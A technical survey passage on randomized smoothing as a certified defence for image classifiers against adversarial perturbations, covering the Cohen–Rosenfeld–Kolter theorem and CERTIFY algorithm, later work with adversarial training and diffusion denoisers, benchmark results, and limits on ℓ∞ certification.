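# Randomized smoothing after Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019): follow-up work and limits of the certificates

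## The randomized smoothing certificate and how it is computed

Randomized smoothing is a method for making a classifier provably resistant to small changes in its input. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on them, and takes the most common answer. Researchers developed it mainly for image classifiers, as a defence against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, chosen to make the classifier answer wrongly. Such changes easily fool ordinary neural networks. A large enough change can still fool a smoothed classifier, but for each image one can compute a distance within which no perturbation will alter the answer.

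By 2019 researchers had proposed many defences against such attacks, but few had lasted. Most were empirical, meaning that their designers had tested them against existing attacks but had no proof that other attacks would fail. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) give two examples in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. One group proposed a training technique called distillation as a robust defence, and another group broke it. Others argued that the slight rotation and rescaling from a moving camera would make adversarial images ineffective in the real world, until a new attack produced images that still worked under both.

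Certified defences come with a proof. Before randomized smoothing, the proof came from analysing the network itself, which was difficult for large networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes two kinds of earlier method. Exact methods determine whether a harmful perturbation exists within a given distance, but nobody had shown one working on a network with more than about 100,000 activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes). Conservative methods can handle larger networks, but they sometimes decline to certify an image that is safe, and none had worked on a network able to classify ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

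### Smoothing a classifier

Take any classifier f, usually a neural network, and call it the base classifier. Choose a noise level σ, the standard deviation of the Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to add to each pixel value, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The smoothed classifier g is then defined by

g(x) = the class that f returns most often on x + ε,

where x is the image and ε is a fresh draw of noise each time. The same σ applies to every image.

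Two common measures of a perturbation's size are the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. Gaussian smoothing gives its guarantee in the ℓ2 norm, which implies only a weak ℓ∞ guarantee when images are large. On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, an ℓ2 norm of 1.0 is enough to change one value from black to white, 100 values by 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each.

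The certified radius R of an image is the ℓ2 distance within which g's prediction provably stays the same. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. A misclassified image doesn't count, however large its radius.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Lecuyer and colleagues had proposed the method a year earlier, in 2018, under the name PixelDP. PixelDP borrows from differential privacy, a theory of how to add noise to computations on a database so that changing one record barely shifts the results. It treats the pixels as the records, so the same mathematics limits how far a small change to an image can shift the classifier's output. This gave the first certified defence to work on ImageNet, with 60% certified accuracy at radius 0.1. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues,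 2018) then derived a larger radius using the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Both guarantees were loose, meaning that g was always more robust than the formula could show.

### The theorem

Suppose that on noisy copies of x, f returns its most frequent class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer at x + δ as at x for every perturbation δ with an ℓ2 norm below

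R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The radius grows with the noise level σ and with the lead of the top class over the runner-up. With only two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A, so Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −Φ⁻¹(p_A) and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

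For example, with two classes, σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is R = 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. With the same inputs, the earlier formulas give a radius of about 0.20 for Lecuyer and colleagues and about 0.52 for Li and colleagues.

The proof for two classes starts with a fixed perturbation δ. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around x, and those of x + δ form a cloud of the same shape around x + δ. The only thing known about f is that it returns class A on a share p_A of the cloud around x. g still returns A at x + δ only if f returns A on more than half of the cloud around x + δ.

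Since f could be anything, the safe course is to find the worst f that fits the known fact. Imagine an adversary who gets to design it. The adversary must give class A a region of the input space that contains a share p_A of the cloud around x, and wants that region to contain as little as possible of the cloud around x + δ. Every point z has a price, namely the density of the cloud around x + δ at z divided by the density of the cloud around x at z. The adversary should take the cheapest points first. For two Gaussians of equal width the price works out as exp(δᵀz/σ² + a constant), where δᵀz measures how far z lies in the direction of δ. Nothing else about z matters. The cheapest points are therefore the ones farthest back from δ, and the adversary starts there and works forward until the region holds p_A of the cloud around x. What results is a half-space: everything on one side of a flat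 boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. (This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result of 1933 about the most powerful way to tell two hypotheses apart.)

It remains to see where the boundary falls. Along any one direction the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so the half-space must end at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) beyond x. From x + δ that boundary is closer by the length of δ, written ‖δ‖. The worst f therefore returns A on noisy copies of x + δ with probability

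Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example above, a perturbation of length 0.5 can drag the vote for A down from 90% to 61% at worst. At length 0.64 the worst case is a tie, and at length 1.0 it is 24%.

With more than two classes, the adversary uses two half-spaces at once, reducing the top class's votes with one and increasing the runner-up's votes with the other. The general formula has a factor of one half because both changes narrow the gap between the two classes.

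The same argument explains why the guaranteed radius is so small compared with the noise. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so noise at σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 norm of about 194, some 300 times the radius in the example. But the proof depends only on the component of the noise along δ, which has a standard deviation of just σ.

### What the theorem assumes, and in what sense it is tight

The proof uses no information about f except p_A, so the certificate holds for every f with that p_A, including a random one. This matters in practice because nobody knows which regularity conditions a large modern network satisfies. Rival methods either assumed a particular architecture or needed extensive rework for each new one.

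The worst case also shows that R is the largest radius that can be certified from p_A and p_B alone. The half-space classifier is a possible f with the required p_A, and its smoothed version switches class just beyond radius R in the direction of δ. For the same reason, no set of perturbations that contains the ball of radius R and any point outside it can be certified from the same information.

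The certified radius is tight in the sense that no larger radius follows from the two probabilities alone, but a particular g may still be robust beyond it. If f is a two-class linear classifier, smoothing leaves f unchanged and R is the true distance to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues also construct an f on the number line that returns class B on an interval around 0 and class A everywhere else, with the interval just short enough that noise centered at 0 lands in it slightly less than half the time. Noise centered anywhere else lands there even less often, so g returns A everywhere, yet the radius the theorem certifies at 0 can be arbitrarily close to zero.

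Real networks lie somewhere between. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, looking for perturbations that would change its prediction on correctly classified images. They succeeded on 17% of images when the perturbation could be up to 1.5 times the certified radius, and on 53% at up to twice the radius. So for about half the images, the true robust radius is at most twice the certified radius. The other images may be more robust than that, or the attack may have missed perturbations that would have worked.

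### CERTIFY

The theorem requires p_A, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. The paper's algorithm, CERTIFY, therefore estimates it by sampling.

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most frequent class as a guess at g's answer.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get the guessed class. From the count, compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. (The paper uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard exact method for proportions.)
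3. If the lower bound is above one half, return the guessed class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain, that is, return no answer.

For example, if 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the guessed class, the lower bound is about 0.989, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is about 1.1.

The two batches have to be separate. The class that gets the most votes in a sample has probably had some luck in that sample, so reusing those votes would overstate p_A. A wrong guess in step 1 does little harm, because a class that isn't g's answer has a true probability of at most one half, so the lower bound in step 2 will almost never exceed one half.

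CERTIFY assumes that every vote not cast for the top class goes to a single rival, instead of estimating p_B. This worst-case assumption can make the certified radius much smaller. Suppose p_A is 0.7 and no other class gets more than 0.1. At σ = 0.5, the full formula gives a radius of 0.45, while CERTIFY's shortcut gives 0.26. Cohen and colleagues observed that the leftover votes go to one runner-up much more often than they spread evenly over the other classes. When they do go to one runner-up, the shortcut reduces the radius only slightly.

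The remaining 0.1% is the error rate, α = 0.001 in the paper. For any given image, there is at most a one in a thousand chance that unrepresentative noise samples make CERTIFY return a radius within which g is not robust. This chance does not depend on the attacker's skill. Because of these possible errors, every reported certified accuracy is approximate, and the paper derives a correction. For a reported 49% on 500 test images, the corrected lower bound is about 48% for those images, again at 99.9% confidence, so the published figures can be used without adjustment.

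### The ceiling on the radius

A more serious consequence of sampling is that it limits the radius CERTIFY can return. In the theorem, R goes to infinity as p_A approaches 1, but no finite number of samples is enough to prove that p_A is 1.

Take the best possible case, in which all n samples agree. If the true probability were p, the chance of n agreements in a row would be pⁿ. The lower bound at confidence 1 − α is the value of p at which that chance drops to α, so it is α^(1/n), and the largest radius that CERTIFY can ever return is

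σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With α = 0.001, 100 samples can certify a radius of at most about 1.5σ. Ten thousand samples raise this limit to 3.2σ, and 100,000 raise it to 3.8σ (the paper rounds this to 4σ). A million would raise it only to about 4.3σ. The tails of a Gaussian thin out so fast that each further step in radius requires many times more samples than the last, even for a classifier that never changes its answer. Raising σ is the practical way to certify a larger radius, but more noise tends to lower accuracy.

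### Results on ImageNet

The theorem holds however f was trained, but the certificate is useful only if f classifies noisy images correctly. A network trained only on clean images generally doesn't, because in so many dimensions a noisy image is unlike anything in its training set. Cohen and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise to the training images, as Lecuyer and colleagues had. In their tests, training with the same σ that g would later use worked best, and too little noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

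For ImageNet, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, at each of three noise levels. They ran CERTIFY on 500 test images, which took 110 seconds per image. The table shows the certified accuracy of each smoothed classifier. The column for radius 0 shows ordinary accuracy, without an attacker.

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
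|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

The headline figures are the best in each column: 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1.0 and 12% at radius 3.0. Random guessing would score 0.1%. With 500 images the sampling error is around two percentage points, so the gap between 49% and 46% is too small to mean much, but the general pattern is clear enough. More noise makes larger radii possible but lowers accuracy at small radii, including ordinary accuracy, which falls from 67% to 44%.

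The zeros come from the ceiling. At σ = 0.25 CERTIFY cannot return a radius above 0.95, and at σ = 0.50 it cannot go above 1.9, whatever the network does. (A summary table near the front of the paper credits the 19% at radius 2.0 to σ = 0.50, which must be a slip, as the ceiling rules it out. The full results in the appendix assign it to σ = 1.00.)

No other certified method could run on ImageNet for comparison. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, the strongest alternative was Wong and colleagues' 2018 method. Smoothing with a 110-layer network did better at every radius. Part of the advantage came from the larger network, which the other method could not use, but smoothing also did better at all but the smallest radii when both used the same small architecture. Cohen and colleagues attributed this to the other method's training procedure, which constrains a network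 so heavily that many of its weights end up at zero.

### What the authors expected to follow

Cohen and colleagues thought plain training with noise could be improved, perhaps by training f to maximise the certified accuracy of g at a chosen radius. Later base classifiers have raised certified accuracy a good deal.

They also suspected that other kinds of noise would give similarly natural guarantees for other norms. Li and colleagues had already shown that Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, gives a guarantee in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values. The radius is −λ log(1 − p_A + p_B), where λ is the scale of the noise, and it is tight when there are two classes. Results for other norms have been less encouraging. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) describes the gains from alternative noise distributions as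 limited, and several groups have proved that there is a barrier for ℓ∞.

Their broadest claim is that smoothing reduces adversarial robustness, an unsolved problem, to the "comparably solved domain of supervised learning". This is logically sound. The theorem requires only a high p_A, so any advance in classifying noisy images improves certified robustness without further proof. How much that helps depends on how well classifiers handle heavy noise, and in 2019 they did not handle it very well. At σ = 1.00 the smoothed classifier was right on 44% of ImageNet images, and only those images could count toward certified accuracy at radius 2.0 or 3.0.

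## Raising certified accuracy with better base classifiers

Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 rose from 49% in 2019 to 71% in 2022, with no change to the theorem or to CERTIFY. The gains came from base classifiers with a higher p_A. If f correctly classifies 99% of a photograph's noisy copies instead of 90%, the certified radius grows from 1.28σ to 2.33σ. The two main ways to raise p_A are to train f harder on noisy images and to denoise the images before f classifies them.

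### Training on attacks against the smoothed classifier

In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) combined Cohen and colleagues' noise training with adversarial training. This older technique repeatedly searches for a small perturbation that makes the current network err, then trains the network on the perturbed image with its correct label. Applying it to the base classifier f alone didn't help enough, because it makes f robust but not the smoothed classifier g. Their method, SmoothAdv, searches for perturbations that fool g.

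A vote count gives the search no gradient to follow, so SmoothAdv works with the probabilities that the network assigns to each class. Write F(x)_y for the probability of the correct class y. The attack looks for the perturbation δ, up to a chosen length, that maximises

−log( average over ε of F(x + δ + ε)_y ),

where ε is the Gaussian noise. Cohen and colleagues had tried a similar formula with the logarithm inside the average,

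average over ε of −log F(x + δ + ε)_y,

and found the resulting attacks ineffective. This second formula looks for a perturbation that fools f and goes on fooling it under noise, which is a different target from g.

The average of the logs and the log of the average can rank two attacks in opposite orders. Suppose there are two classes. Under one perturbation, F gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on nine noisy copies in ten and 0.0001 on the tenth. Under another, it gives 0.4 on every copy. The correct class keeps 90% of the votes under the first perturbation but gets none under the second, so only the second makes g misclassify the input. By the average of the logs, however, the first is the stronger attack, at 1.02 against 0.92, because a single confident mistake dominates the average. The log of the average gives 0.21 and 0.92, which is the right order.

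Nobody can compute the average over all possible noise, so Salman and colleagues drew m noise samples, averaged the resulting probabilities and differentiated the log of that average. The estimate is slightly biased but approaches the true gradient as m grows. During training they used between one and eight samples, since each requires another pass through the network. With one sample, the two formulas give the same estimate. They also tried an unbiased estimate that needs no gradients from the network, but it produced a weak attack, probably because it varied too much from sample to sample.

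For each training image, the loop is as follows.

1. Draw m noise samples.
2. Start from the clean image and take several steps in the direction that most increases the attack's objective, estimating the gradient with those samples and keeping the perturbation within the allowed length.
3. Add the same m noise samples to the perturbed image, and adjust the network's weights towards the correct label on all m copies.

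Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 49% to 56% on ImageNet and from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10, with the same architectures Cohen and colleagues used. At radius 2.0 on ImageNet, it rose from 19% to 28%. Pre-training and extra unlabelled images raised CIFAR-10 accuracy at radius 0.5 to 63%.

Adversarial training is a heuristic that doesn't guarantee robustness by itself, but the certificate's validity doesn't depend on it because CERTIFY samples the finished network. If the training had failed, CERTIFY would return smaller radii or abstain. Salman and colleagues state that they offer no new certification method and that their gains come from better base classifiers.

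Those gains are uneven. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, compared plain noise training with SmoothAdv and several later training methods. The newer methods raised p_A on images that f already handled well and lowered it on hard ones. This can raise the average certified radius, which many papers use to rank methods, because moving p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much radius as moving it from 0 to 0.76. Misclassified images count as zero in the average. Sun and colleagues proved that a classifier that always returns the same class can reach any average, given enough samples. They also set a record average on CIFAR-10 with techniques that included discarding hard images during training. Certified accuracy at a fixed radius is harder to inflate, since each image counts only once however large its radius.

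### Putting a denoiser in front of the classifier

SmoothAdv requires training a new classifier, which takes a lot of compute and is impossible for someone who only rents access to an existing one. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a denoiser in front of it, a second network that tries to recover the clean image from a noisy one. The theorem applies to the pair as a single base classifier.

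They compared two ways to train the denoiser. The usual reconstruction loss, the squared difference between the denoised image and the original, gives every pixel the same weight, so a denoiser can achieve a low loss while blurring the few details that separate one class from another. Their alternative, the stability loss, penalises the denoiser when the classifier's prediction on the denoised image differs from its prediction on the clean one. On CIFAR-10, with full access to the classifier, the stability loss gave higher certified accuracy. On ImageNet it took too much compute to use from the start, so they trained with the reconstruction loss first and then fine-tuned with the stability loss.

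The stability loss requires gradients from the classifier, which can be computed with access to the network's internals (white-box access). Black-box access provides only the classifier's outputs, so Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser against other, publicly available classifiers and relied on it to transfer to the black-box classifier.

On ImageNet at radius 0.5, an ordinary ResNet-50 without a denoiser had a certified accuracy of 4%. Adding the denoiser raised this to 31% with black-box access and 33% with white-box access. A classifier trained on noise reached 52% in the same comparison (Cohen and colleagues had reported 49%). The gap widened with the radius, and at 1.0 the white-box denoiser reached 14% while the noise-trained classifier reached 39%.

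Salman and colleagues also tested the method on four commercial vision services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, using 100 images and 100 noisy samples of each. The test showed that a customer can obtain certificates for a closed service without its owner's help, but it is weaker evidence of how good those certificates are. With 100 samples per image, the radius cannot exceed about 0.38 at the σ of 0.25 used in the paper's main experiments, and with only 100 images the sampling error can reach ten percentage points. The guarantee covers only the majority vote over denoised copies, not the service's answer to a single image.

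### Diffusion models as denoisers

The 2020 denoisers were small networks, each trained for one noise level. Meanwhile, other researchers were building much stronger denoisers to generate images. These diffusion models start from pure noise and remove it in many small steps, which they learn to do by reconstructing training images from noisy versions. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined a published diffusion model with a published classifier without retraining either.

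The only technical step is to match the two kinds of noise. Smoothing adds noise to an image at full strength, x + ε. A diffusion model expects a blend,

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · (standard Gaussian noise),

where t is a timestep and α_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. Multiplying x + ε by √α_t gives the image the right weight and leaves noise with variance α_t σ². Setting this equal to 1 − α_t gives

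σ² = (1 − α_t) / α_t.

One looks up the timestep that satisfies this condition, scales the noisy image and runs the denoiser. These models use pixel values from −1 to 1, so noise of 0.5 on the usual 0-to-1 scale becomes 1.0, and α_t is one half.

A diffusion model generates an image in hundreds of steps. At each step it estimates the clean image, mixes that estimate with the current noisy image, and adds a little fresh noise. Carlini and colleagues stopped after the first estimate, which gave blurry images that were mostly faithful to the original. Running all the steps gave sharp images, but some of the detail was invented, and the classifier then recognised the wrong object. The noise added at each step destroys information about the original, and the model replaces it with plausible detail.

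Later comparisons support this explanation. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) compared one-step denoising with DensePure, a many-step method, using the same ImageNet classifier. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 61.0% for one-step denoising and 57.0% for DensePure. DensePure did better, at 64.6%, only when it denoised each noisy copy five times and took a vote. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also attributes added variance to the extra steps in a different many-step method.

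The fresh noise seems to be more of a problem than the number of steps. Carlini and colleagues also tried a deterministic sampler, which takes 18 steps and adds no noise. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1.0, a standard classifier correctly classified 53.8% of images denoised this way, against 35.8% after one-step denoising. With a stronger classifier the gain was smaller, from 50.8% to 54.0%. These figures are for ordinary accuracy, not certified accuracy. The sampler also needs 35 runs of the diffusion model per image, which is a serious burden because each certificate requires denoising thousands of images.

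Diffusion models are built to remove noise over many steps, yet they beat purpose-built denoisers in a single step, apparently because they train on every noise level at once. When Carlini and colleagues trained a diffusion model only at σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly labeled 60.1% of the images the model denoised at that level. Training on the full range of noise levels raised this to 72.3%.

On 1,000 ImageNet images, the combination reached a certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier result. At radius 3.0 it reached only 13.1%, while a specially trained ensemble reached 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suggest that under heavy noise even a single denoising step adds content that wasn't in the original image. Their smaller number of samples probably explains some of the gap as well, since they used 10,000 per image and the ensemble was certified with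 100,000. At σ = 1.0, certifying a radius of 3.0 allows about 100 wrong votes in 100,000 but only three in 10,000.

### How free the robustness is

Carlini and colleagues' main result is "for free" in the sense that they trained nothing for it. They used a diffusion model and a classifier that other people had already trained. The diffusion model has 552 million parameters and the classifier 305 million, together about 33 times as many as the ResNet-50 that Cohen et al. used in 2019. The classifier was also trained on more data than ImageNet contains.

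In an experiment on CIFAR-10, either outside data or fine-tuning was enough to beat the best earlier method that used no extra data, which had a certified accuracy of 60.4% at radius 0.5. A classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, with no fine-tuning, reached 55.7%. Fine-tuning it on denoised images raised this to 63.8%. A larger classifier pretrained on outside data reached 63.0% without fine-tuning.

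The quality of the classifier also explains much of the ImageNet result. Lei and colleagues got 61.0% with the same method as Carlini and colleagues, but their classifier had an ordinary accuracy of 81% rather than 89%. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) used the diffusion denoiser on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110, the architecture of the 2019 experiments. Without fine-tuning, its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 45.2%, only slightly above the original 43%.

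### Fitting the classifier to the denoiser

Fine-tuning helps because denoised images still differ slightly from clean ones. Hedayatnia and colleagues express the denoised image as the original plus σ times the difference between the true noise and the model's estimate of it. The same estimation error therefore moves the image further from the classifier's training data when there is more noise.

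Their correction keeps the diffusion model fixed and retrains the classifier. For each training image, they draw random noise, adjust it in the direction that most increases the classifier's error after denoising, and train the classifier on the result. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy from 68% to 74% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 29% at radius 3.0, compared with fine-tuning on random noise. But they tested only 100 images, so each of these figures has a standard error of more than four percentage points.

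Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) had taken almost the opposite approach to the same mismatch in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*. They argue that if denoising has turned a dog into a cat, training the classifier to call it a dog does harm. They therefore fine-tune only on denoised images that the classifier still labels correctly, and add adversarial perturbations only when it labels every denoised copy of an image correctly. When they removed the restriction on adversarial perturbations, ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0 fell from 48.1% to 11.2%. Hedayatnia and colleagues use no such filter and still report gains, perhaps because they perturb the noise before denoising, usually by a single step, while Jang and colleagues perturb the denoised image.

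### Choosing the noise level for each image

Published results usually give the best certified accuracy at each radius from several smoothed classifiers, but a deployed system uses only one. Carlini and colleagues' 71.1% at radius 0.5 comes from their σ = 0.25 classifier, which certifies nothing at radius 1.0. Their σ = 1.0 classifier reaches 29.5% at radius 2.0 but only 50.0% at 0.5.

The best noise level differs between images, so choosing σ separately for each would help. But the theorem compares the votes at x and at x + δ under the same σ. If σ depends on the image, an attacker might change the answer by changing which σ the system selects. Some earlier methods dealt with this by storing regions around the inputs they had already seen, which made each answer depend on previous inputs.

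Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that σ need only be constant near the image being classified. If the choice of σ provably stays the same within distance R_σ, and the classification at that σ has certified radius R_c, then the prediction is certified within the smaller of the two radii. Their system also uses smoothing to choose σ. A first network predicts a noise level for each noisy copy of the image, the system takes the most common prediction, and CERTIFY computes R_σ for that choice. A second smoothed classifier then labels the image at the chosen level. Each stage gets half of the permitted error rate.

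The abstract reports gains in certified accuracy of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% on ImageNet at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. These are relative improvements over another method that varies the noise. At radius 0.5, accuracy rises from 55.8% to 60.6%. An off-the-shelf classifier with a fixed σ of 0.5 did better than the dual system at all three radii, reaching 64.4% at radius 0.5, but it certifies nothing at radius 2.0, where the dual system reaches 17.0%. The method therefore covers small and large radii with one system, but it doesn't raise the best accuracy at any of them.

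### The best current results

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet for the strongest methods, with the 2019 result for comparison. Each figure is the highest accuracy across the noise levels tested.

| Method | Networks | Test images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | ResNet-50, 26M parameters | 500 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
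| Carlini and colleagues | 552M denoiser, 305M classifier | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Jang and colleagues | 552M denoiser, 87M classifier | 1,000 | 71.9% | 60.1% | 45.8% | 39.4% |
| Lei and colleagues | One vision transformer | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 552M denoiser, 87M classifier | 100 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest certified accuracy, but Jang and colleagues measured theirs on ten times as many images, so their figures are safer to quote. Their classifier was pretrained on LAION-2B, a set of two billion captioned images, before they fine-tuned about 1% of its weights. Since 2022, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 has improved little, if at all, because the difference between 71.1% and 71.9% is within sampling error. At radius 2.0 it rose from 29.5% to 39.4%, far more than sampling error could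 explain.

Lei and colleagues' network denoises and classifies in one pass. They trained it on ImageNet to give similar internal representations to versions of the same image at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tuned it for each σ. It loses some accuracy at small radii but takes far less compute to run than a diffusion model.

On CIFAR-10, Jang and colleagues report 68.0% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 on 1,000 images, with a classifier pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. Hedayatnia and colleagues report 46.6% at radius 1.0 on 500 images, with a ResNet-110.

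Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (April 2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report a much higher CIFAR-10 figure, 81.1% at radius 0.5, for a network trained without noise. To estimate p_A, they approximate the network near each image by a linear function, work out how noise would spread through that approximation, and sample from the result instead of running the network on noisy copies. The confidence bound covers the sampling error but not the approximation error, which can be very large. When they used standard sampling on a network trained without noise, the certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 0.8%, and the smoothed classifier was right on only 8.4% of images even without an attack, slightly worse than guessing. The theorem requires the p_A of the real network, so the 81.1% is not a certified accuracy in the same sense as the other figures.

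The same comparison lists 78.4% for UCAN, a 2025 method by Hong and colleagues that adds different amounts of noise to different pixels. With uneven noise, the certified region is an ellipsoid instead of a ball and extends farther in some directions than in others, so the 78.4% isn't directly comparable either.

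## Limits on certification when every pixel can change

The certificates described so far cover perturbations up to a given ℓ2 norm. Much of the research on adversarial examples uses the ℓ∞ norm instead, which allows a small change to every pixel value at once. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) calls this the most standard threat model, meaning the set of changes an attacker may make. Common limits are 8/255 and 16/255 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Changes that small are hard to see in any one place, but over a whole image they add up to a large ℓ2 norm.

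### Converting an ℓ2 certificate

If an attacker may change each of the d values in an image by up to r, the largest perturbation changes all of them by r and has ℓ2 norm r√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore implies an ℓ∞ certificate of radius R/√d. With Gaussian noise, no larger ℓ∞ radius follows from p_A and p_B alone, because the worst-case half-space in the proof can face any direction, including that of a perturbation that changes every value by the same amount.

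For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55.4, so certifying against changes of up to 2/255 in every pixel value requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. Salman and colleagues' best SmoothAdv classifier had a certified accuracy of 68.2% at that radius, compared with 63.8% for the best earlier result. Changes of up to 8/255 require a radius of about 1.74, and SmoothAdv's certified accuracy at 1.75 was only 24%.

The certificates are much weaker for larger images. For a 224 by 224 colour image, √d is about 388, so certifying a change of even 1/255 to every pixel value requires an ℓ2 radius of about 1.5. At that radius on ImageNet, SmoothAdv reached 38.2% certified accuracy, against 28.6% for Cohen and colleagues' classifiers. The 29% that Hedayatnia and colleagues later reported at radius 3.0 corresponds to a change of about 2/255. A change of 8/255 requires a radius of 12.2. With 100,000 samples, CERTIFY cannot return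 a radius above 3.8σ, so even if f gave the same answer on every noisy copy, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the difference between black and white.

Cohen and colleagues had hoped that other kinds of noise would suit other norms, and this worked for the ℓ1 norm. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, replaced Laplace noise with uniform noise and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 48% to 55% at ℓ1 radius 0.5, and from 14% to 25% at radius 4.0. They found no comparable improvement for ℓ∞, where noise that spreads equally in all directions, as Gaussian noise does, beat the alternatives on CIFAR-10.

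### Independent noise in each pixel

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise drawn independently for each pixel value from one symmetric distribution. They measured changes to the image with ℓp norms, which raise the size of each pixel value's change to the power p, add up the results and take the p-th root. They showed that for p above 2, with the noise level σ and the class probabilities fixed, the largest certifiable radius shrinks at least as fast as d^(1/p − 1/2), where d is the number of pixel values. For ℓ∞, the limit as p grows, this rate is 1/√d.

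The proof uses a very simple classifier, which adds up all the pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. Independent noise partly cancels in the sum, so the total has a standard deviation of only σ√d. An attacker who raises every value by r gets no such cancellation and moves the total by rd. The attack succeeds once rd exceeds the distance to the threshold, and for a given p_A that distance is at most a fixed multiple of σ√d. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean, supplies the multiple. With two classes, the result is

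r ≤ σ / √(2d(1 − p_A)).

At p_A = 0.9, this bound limits the ℓ∞ radius to 2.24σ/√d. Gaussian noise already certifies 1.28σ/√d, so other independent noise can improve on it by at most about 75% at the same p_A. The bound becomes loose when p_A is close to 1, so Kumar and colleagues derived a second one for generalized Gaussian noise, a family that includes Laplace and Gaussian noise and approaches uniform noise at one extreme. At p_A = 0.999, the second bound limits every member of the family to 3.4 times the Gaussian radius, and this factor falls towards 2.8 as p_A approaches 1. Uniform noise does far worse than Gaussian noise, because its ℓ∞ radius is always below 2√3σ/d, which for CIFAR-10 is less than a twentieth of the Gaussian radius at p_A = 0.9.

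These comparisons hold p_A fixed, so one shape of noise might still give larger certificates if it led to a higher p_A. Kumar and colleagues retrained a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 for each shape and found that, for a typical image, p_A depended on σ and hardly at all on the shape.

### A limit for any noise distribution

Blum and colleagues dropped the assumption of independence. They proved that if a certificate must hold for every f, on every image whose score gap p_A − p_B exceeds Δ, then the noise distribution must stay almost the same after any shift the attacker is allowed to make.

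For the certificate to hold for every f, no allowed shift v may change the probability that a noisy copy of x lands in any given region by more than Δ. Suppose noisy copies of x land in some region much more often than noisy copies of x + v do. One can then design an f that favours class A inside the region and class B outside it, tuned so that A wins clearly at x but only ties at x + v, which would make the certificate at x false.

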